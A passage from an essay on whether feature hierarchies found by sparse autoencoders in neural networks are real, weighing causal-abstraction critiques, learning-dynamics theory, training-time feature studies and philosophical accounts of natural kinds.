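Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Flexible maps matched a simple algorithm for this task to Pythia models almost perfectly, including models with random weights that couldn't do the task. On a task about whether pairs of objects are the same, the maps reached over 80% on an untrained network. But a different algorithm for that second task stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because even the most flexible map wasn't flexible enough.

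In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps, which can only rotate the activation space, rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. Researchers can therefore use the untrained network as a control. If the same kind of map fits it equally well, the result reflects the map rather than anything the network learned.

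### Do the replies save causal tests?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but dispute what follows from it. They say a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that can be matched to it, because the match allows control. But they argue that most of these algorithms explain nothing, since a good explanation should predict what the network will do in untested cases. For instance, a child who has learned a general rule for comparing pairs of shapes and pairs of faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

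Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A flexible map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. Ordinary held-out data had not revealed the problem because its sentences used the same names as the training data. A test of a hierarchy should therefore include new members of the family. If a researcher finds the food direction using potatoes and cheese, removing it should have the same kind of effect on texts about soup.

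Allowing only linear maps would rule out the lookup tables, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can create false mechanisms too. In its hypothetical example, a neuron added to a language model registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no connection to anything later in the model. The model also has a direction that decides whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping a man for a woman makes the verb plural.

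Some arithmetic shows how. Let the gender neuron be $g = -3$ for a man and $3$ for a woman, and let the verb be plural when the number direction $n$ is above zero. Both sentences are singular, with $n = -1$. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For the man, $u = -4/\sqrt{2}$ and $w = -2/\sqrt{2}$. For the woman, $u = 2/\sqrt{2}$. If we put the woman's $u$ into the sentence about the man and convert back, we get

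$$n = \frac{u - w}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{2 + 2}{2} = 2.$$

The verb becomes "are". An experimenter would conclude that the model makes verbs agree with gender, although the gender neuron does nothing. The swap has moved information from a direction that does not affect the output into one that does.

*Parasite Features* reports such false mechanisms in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. In a hierarchy, such a map might create a false parent concept by joining a direction that separates animals from plants to an unrelated one that promotes the word "dog". A related paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), points out more generally that even if a network and an algorithm agree perfectly under intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each step of the algorithm.

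In response to an earlier example of this kind, defenders of causal abstraction argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the model normally ignores. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, but less convincing if the aim is to find out how the model is organised, because a link that exists only during the experiment is an artifact.

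The danger is greatest when the search for directions uses the results of the interventions. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so its training doesn't use those results. A researcher could choose parent and child features from their firing patterns and fix those choices before removing any of the features from the model. The directions might still be mixtures, for the reasons that affect SAEs, but nobody would have adjusted them to make the interventions succeed. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they froze their measure before testing it on new families.

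## What in a neural network could play the part of common descent?

Gnoli's *Genealogical classification* quotes Darwin's view that "community of descent is the hidden bond which naturalists have been unconsciously seeking". Descent gave cladists a reason to expect groups within groups, because branching lineages produce them. It also gave them a reason to think only one tree was correct, because the lineages had branched in only one order.

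A researcher with two conflicting hierarchies of features has nothing like common descent to appeal to. Magnus (2014), in *John Stuart Mill on taxonomy and natural kinds*, distinguishes what marks a category as natural from what in the world makes it natural, two questions often conflated in debates about classification. Stability and congruence are marks, and in biology descent usually explains them. For features, the candidate explanations are the network's training history, the statistics of the text it learned from, and how its later layers use its earlier ones.

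### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out the clearest case of a network that develops a hierarchy, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their network receives an item $x$ and predicts its properties by multiplying by two weight matrices:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$$

A single matrix could compute the same function, but two matrices learn it in a different order.

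Their example has four items. In the slightly enlarged version below, 1 means that the item has the property.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode combines a contrast between items with the properties that go with it, and has a strength $s$, its singular value. For animals against plants, give each animal a weight of ½ and each plant −½, then add up each column. "Grows" cancels to 0, "moves" gives 1, "has roots" gives −1, and the other four properties give ½ or −½. The strength is the length of this list of numbers:

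$$s = \sqrt{0 + 1 + 1 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

For canary against salmon, the weights are 0.71 and −0.71. "Moves" now cancels, leaving only "flies" and "swims", and the strength is 1. The broader contrast is stronger because more properties correlate with it.

Let $a$ be how much of a mode the network has learned. If the weights start out small, Saxe and colleagues' solution amounts to

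$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow while $a$ is small, and a larger $s$ speeds it up. Starting from a tiny value $\varepsilon$, the network learns the mode in a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a single matrix the time is $\tau \ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which hardly depends on $s$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

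| Mode | Strength | Time with two matrices | Time with one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1τ | 5.6τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0τ | 5.2τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 4.6τ |

The deeper network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. If it had fully learned the first two modes and none of the others, it would predict "flies" with a strength of 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this kind of temporary error to the false beliefs of young children, some of whom say that worms have bones. The last modes then raise the canary's score to 1 and lower the salmon's to 0.

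The network learns the broad mode, which separates animals from plants, before the narrow mode, which separates the canary from the salmon, but the narrow mode doesn't derive from the broad one the way a species derives from its ancestors. The equation for each mode contains only that mode's own strength. So if we delete "moves" and "has roots" from the table, the contrast between animals and plants weakens from 1.73 to 1, while the contrast between canary and salmon keeps its strength of 1 and still takes 4.6τ to learn. A plot of the items' positions in the hidden layer over time nevertheless looks very much like a family tree, with the canary and the salmon moving away from the plants together before they separate.

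The order in which a network learns categories depends on how sharply they differ, not on their breadth as such. Saxe and colleagues show that if categories of medium breadth, such as birds, differ from each other especially sharply, the network learns those first.

### Do narrow features branch from broad ones?

Large models aren't linear, so the order in which they develop has to be determined by experiment. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer that followed the theory closely. It was trained on an artificial grammar with nested categories, and its word vectors had separated into the middle-level categories by step 69,000 and into the finest ones only by step 134,000. Jian and Manning (2026) found in *Humans and transformer LMs* that GPT-2 small showed behaviour typical of a whole class of words before behaviour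 specific to single words.

Studies of features give less tidy results. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used separate SAEs at six checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this study and a later one found that features for tokens and surface statistics appeared before abstract or cross-lingual ones. The early features therefore included those for single tokens, which are about as narrow as a feature can be.

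*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) counted two kinds of feature in an image model. Class features responded mainly to one category of image, and superclass features responded about equally to two to ten categories that share an immediate parent in WordNet.

| Epoch | Class features | Superclass features | Other active features |
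|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 755 |
| 100 | 259 | 22 | 678 |
| 200 | 401 | 35 | 872 |
| 300 | 461 | 42 | 903 |

Superclass features didn't come first. But the definition would miss a feature for animals in general, because ImageNet, the image collection used here, has hundreds of animal categories. So some of the 755 other features at epoch 1 could have been very broad.

Dates that come from a model's outputs may also be too late, because a model can hold information before it can express it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the unembedding, the last step of a language model, develops during training. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are". When the same internal state was combined with the unembedding from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. Jian and Manning measured next-word predictions,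 so part of the order they found could come from the unembedding. *Learning to Read Out* also found that broad WordNet categories became readable from the unembedding between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, but it didn't compare levels of the hierarchy.

Even a clear order from broad to narrow wouldn't show that one feature came from another. To show that, researchers need to follow individual features through training, but separately trained SAEs don't number their features the same way. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) deals with this by fitting one joint dictionary to several checkpoints.

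Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained an SAE at each of seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. They found about 50 features per model that persisted through most of training. In the smaller model, 37 of these 51 features were present by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By the end, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were what Stecher and colleagues call descendants, meaning that they lay somewhere below these early features.

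Here, "descendant" means only that a broader feature in the hierarchy has enough activation coverage of the narrower one, which is a weaker relation than branching descent. The links also don't look like a taxonomy. Stecher and colleagues compared the eight tokens that most strongly activate each feature, and in 99.6% of the links among the persistent features, parent and child shared fewer than half of these tokens. For example, one parent responds to words that open a sentence, such as "However" and "If", and the narrow features below it include one for "crime", "brew", "played" and "crowned".

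The hierarchy's growth is also less impressive than it looks from the percentages. In the smaller model, the share of features inside the hierarchy rose from 45% to 62% between steps 80,000 and 120,000, but the number inside rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. The total fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly because the dictionary for the last layer collapsed. A shrinking total doesn't explain the larger model's rise from 23% at step 1,000 to 53%.

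Some apparent births and deaths of features may come from the SAEs rather than the model, because a separate SAE was trained on each checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues repeated the experiment with other seeds and found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but the features themselves may have differed between seeds. Matching the features of two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would show how many births the matching procedure produces when the model hasn't changed.

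An SAE also has its own history. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained SAEs on a frozen layer of Pythia and measured how consistently each feature responded to one part of speech. Features that scored in the top tenth after 5% of the SAE's training finished with an average score of 0.82, and those in the bottom tenth finished with 0.47, against 0.22 by chance. Yang's theory also describes how clusters fitted to fixed data divide as the fit becomes more precise. The data first split along their main axis of variation, and then each part splits again. A researcher who recorded these splits would see a branching history even though the network never changed.

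So far there is no good evidence that narrow features branch from broad ones. About a third of Stecher's persistent features were weakly active before training began, which suggests that training strengthened them rather than deriving them from anything. A direct test would suppress a broad feature throughout training and check whether the narrow ones still appear. The nearest thing to descent with modification may be the reuse of components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and can turn into components that learn a task from examples in the prompt, but in this case a single component changes function without any branching.

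### A tree in the text

Saxe and colleagues' network learned a hierarchy because its data contained one. For their general proof, they generated the data by passing properties down the branches of an artificial evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation on each branch. The network recovered the tree that had produced the data. Nava and Wyart's calculation for word co-occurrence has the same form, although English was not generated from a tree.

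Data can also determine which categories a network learns at all. For a category hidden in noise, Saxe and colleagues define a coherence

$$C = \mathrm{SNR} \times \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}.$$

Here $K_o$ of the $N_o$ items belong to the category, $K_f$ of the $N_f$ properties are typical of it, and SNR measures how much more common those properties are inside the category than outside. The network learns nothing about the category unless $C$ exceeds 1. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with an SNR of 1. A category of 40 items with 40 typical properties has $C = 1600/1265 \approx 1.26$, so the network learns it. With 30 of each, $C$ is 0.71 and the network doesn't.

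If hierarchies come from data in this way, agreement between models is harder to interpret. Two of Saxe's networks that start from different small random weights end with the same similarities between items, and their hidden layers differ only by a rotation. A researcher who found the same tree in both would learn something about the table of canaries and oaks but little about either network.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that models from four families learned tasks in a similar order. They recorded when each model reached a fixed accuracy on each task, and the order had a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Some of the models had different mixtures of training data, so the agreement doesn't depend on one corpus. But different mixtures still share most of the regularities of language, and the models had similar objectives.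 Either could produce a common order.

Gnoli cites the linguist Merritt Ruhlen's explanations for similarity. Two languages can share a structure because both inherited it, one borrowed it, or each developed it separately under similar conditions. Models can become similar in all three ways. Developers copy a model and fine-tune the copies, so the copies' features have a common origin in a fairly strict sense. They also train one model on another's outputs, which is a form of borrowing. Models trained separately on similar text become similar by convergence.

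Cladists try to remove convergence from their evidence because it makes sharks look closely related to dolphins. For features in neural networks, convergence may be most of the evidence. It can support the claim that a hierarchy is in the training text and that networks tend to learn it. The most informative links for studying a single model are those that differ from what co-occurrence in its training text would predict.

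The data may not determine a single tree either. Saxe and colleagues' theory also covers data without a tree structure, including data in which two groupings cut across each other, and the network learns those structures just as readily. Potatoes, for example, are a vegetable, a starchy side dish and an agricultural commodity, and they appear in text alongside different words in each role.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained a diffusion language model and sampled its text at several stages of training. The stretches of coherent text grew longer as training went on. This is a hierarchy of parts and wholes, in which small pieces come before the larger ones they make up, rather than a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. It probably reflects the structure of language as much as the order of canaries and plants does. The term "hierarchical learning" in a study could refer to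 either kind of hierarchy.

### What the later layers use

If neither history nor data makes a hierarchy the network's own, perhaps the network's use of it does. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active on instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. A link between features needs similar conditions. For example, the food feature should be active when the text is about potatoes, and later layers should use it in those cases.

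This candidate has an advantage over the other two because it concerns the finished network and experimenters can test it by intervention, although the best example so far involves the first letters of words. Intervention also separates features that do something from those that only look important. When Stecher and colleagues removed their 51 persistent features from the smaller model, its prediction loss rose by 0.90, from a normal level of about 2.9. Removing 52 narrow features had no clear effect. But the 32 persistent features with reasonably clear labels accounted for almost none of the increase (0.001). Nearly all of it came from 19 features for things like unreadable characters and fragments of Chinese text. The early features with recognisable meanings may be broad and long-lived, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model relied on them.

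The groupings a model uses don't have to form a single tree. English speakers say "how many potatoes" and "how many chairs", but "how much rice" and "how much water". A model has to group potatoes with chairs to choose between "many" and "much", and with rice to predict "eat". A competent model presumably does both, and neither grouping fits inside the other.

Computation doesn't have to run from general to specific. A language model receives the specific word "potatoes" as input and may not represent the general topic, food, until several layers later. In a family tree of computations, potatoes would then be an ancestor of food. Image models often detect colours and textures in early layers and whole objects in deeper ones, so a car may have wheels and windows among its ancestors. These dependencies are real and, unlike similarity, have a direction, but they aren't the relations people usually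 have in mind when they draw a concept hierarchy.

### Classifying things that don't reproduce

Features don't reproduce, but that alone doesn't rule out common descent. Languages don't reproduce either, and French still comes from Latin. Gnoli describes family trees of cornets and of stuffed pasta. These cases, like organisms, involve copying. Speakers learn a language from earlier speakers, and instrument makers work from earlier instruments. Ordinary training has no step that copies a broad feature into two narrower ones.

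Features can also have several parents; the appellant feature has three. Animals sometimes hybridise, and bacteria exchange genes freely. A cladist studying reptiles can usually treat such mixed ancestry as an exception, but nobody knows whether having several parents is an exception among features.

Two models can also learn the same feature from different random initial weights, and within one model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change. A cladist would count wings that evolved twice as two different characters, but an interpretability researcher who finds a feature for food in two unrelated models calls it the same feature because it responds to the same texts. A feature's identity depends on what it does, not on where it came from, and this is probably the deepest difference between features and the characters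 of organisms.

Ideas are similar in this respect, and Fisler and Lecointre have applied cladistics to them. They coded 41 works on biological classification, from the sixteenth century to the twentieth, for 91 characters, such as whether a tree's vertical axis represents time. They then looked for the tree with the fewest changes, found 279 equally short ones, and combined them into a consensus tree.

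Podani and Morrison (2017), in *Categorizing ideas about systematics*, objected that inheritance alone doesn't explain why ideas are similar. An author can adopt one school's principles, revise another's and reject a third's. They reanalysed the same table with average linkage, several kinds of network, and plots that don't sort the works into groups. Many small groups of works remained, but three broad groups appeared that the cladistic analysis had not found, one of which put Hennig together with Sokal and Sneath. A method that can show overlapping groups produced "not a very tree-like network".

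They advise using many methods when the things classified share no ancestry, and trusting the patterns that most methods support. This seems right for features. But their own study shows the limits of this advice, because all their new analyses started from the same table of dissimilarities, in which 21% of the original entries were missing or irrelevant. They also warn that no analysis of this kind can separate historical patterns from patterns with other causes, and the same problem arises with a single trained network.

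### What would count as a real hierarchy?

Philosophers have several accounts of what besides descent could make a group natural, and the most influential is Richard Boyd's. As Ward explains it, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, and the boundaries can be fuzzy. Critics pointed out that biologists group the members of a species by ancestry, not by shared properties. Boyd replied that he never meant these kinds to depend on historical relations. His account is therefore a good fit for features, which have no ancestry.

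For Boyd, the link from food to potatoes would be real if some mechanism in the network or its training maintained it. That mechanism might be a set of weights in a later layer that reads the same direction for every food. One could test for this by damaging the link inside the model and then training the model further on ordinary text. If the link came back each time, something would be maintaining it. Retraining only the SAE would not be a fair test, because the SAE's own training might recreate the link even if nothing in the model maintained it.

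Some of Boyd's successors don't require a mechanism that holds a kind's properties together. One reason, according to Ward, is that quarks seem to be a natural kind although perhaps they have no such mechanism. Matthew Slater requires only that having some of the properties makes the others reliably more likely. A hierarchy that followed word co-occurrence would meet this much easier standard if the links predicted further facts about the features, even if no later layer used them.

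John Dupré thinks there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things, and that more than one of them can be real. Botanists long placed garlic in the lily family because of its flowers. That classification is no use to a cook, who cares about flavour, but garlic really has both the flowers and the flavour. By this standard, a model can have a hierarchy of topics and a separate hierarchy of grammar, and both can be real. Pluralism still rules out the grouping in which a time feature had "Republican" as a child, because the feature's weak activity on political words supports neither a topic nor a grammatical class.

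Laura Franklin-Hall's account places natural kinds between discovery and convenience. On this view, they are the categories that would serve many inquirers with different aims and abilities, not just the people who drew them up. The link from food to potatoes would count if it helped someone steering the model, someone auditing it and someone predicting its mistakes, and if they could find it with different tools. A split that helps only with base64 strings would count for less. But the inquirers so far are very alike. Most of them train SAEs on the same few open models, so a category could serve them all just because it suits SAEs.

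These accounts can disagree about the same result. Suppose a hierarchy appears in every SAE, matches word co-occurrence and predicts which texts will activate new features, but intervening on a parent never affects how the model handles its children. Slater would have reason to accept the hierarchy. Boyd would ask what sustains it, and might accept pressure from the training text as the answer. Someone who thinks only computation matters would reject the hierarchy.

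### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

A pragmatist would leave the general question open. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, rather than by how closely it matches a unique real structure. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar position from their experiments with random seeds, and call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

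On this view, the right dictionary size depends on what it is used for, as the right scale of a map does. Someone who wants to know whether a model is discussing explosives needs a broad feature that rarely misses a case, and may not care if it also activates on fireworks. Someone correcting a model's output about one city needs a narrow feature that doesn't affect its output about other cities. The two could use different dictionaries of the same network, with different hierarchies, without either being mistaken.

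This is sensible advice for choosing tools, but it is less of an alternative to realism than it appears. The person watching for explosives chose that purpose, but the choice doesn't determine whether absorption keeps the broad feature from activating when a text names one particular explosive.
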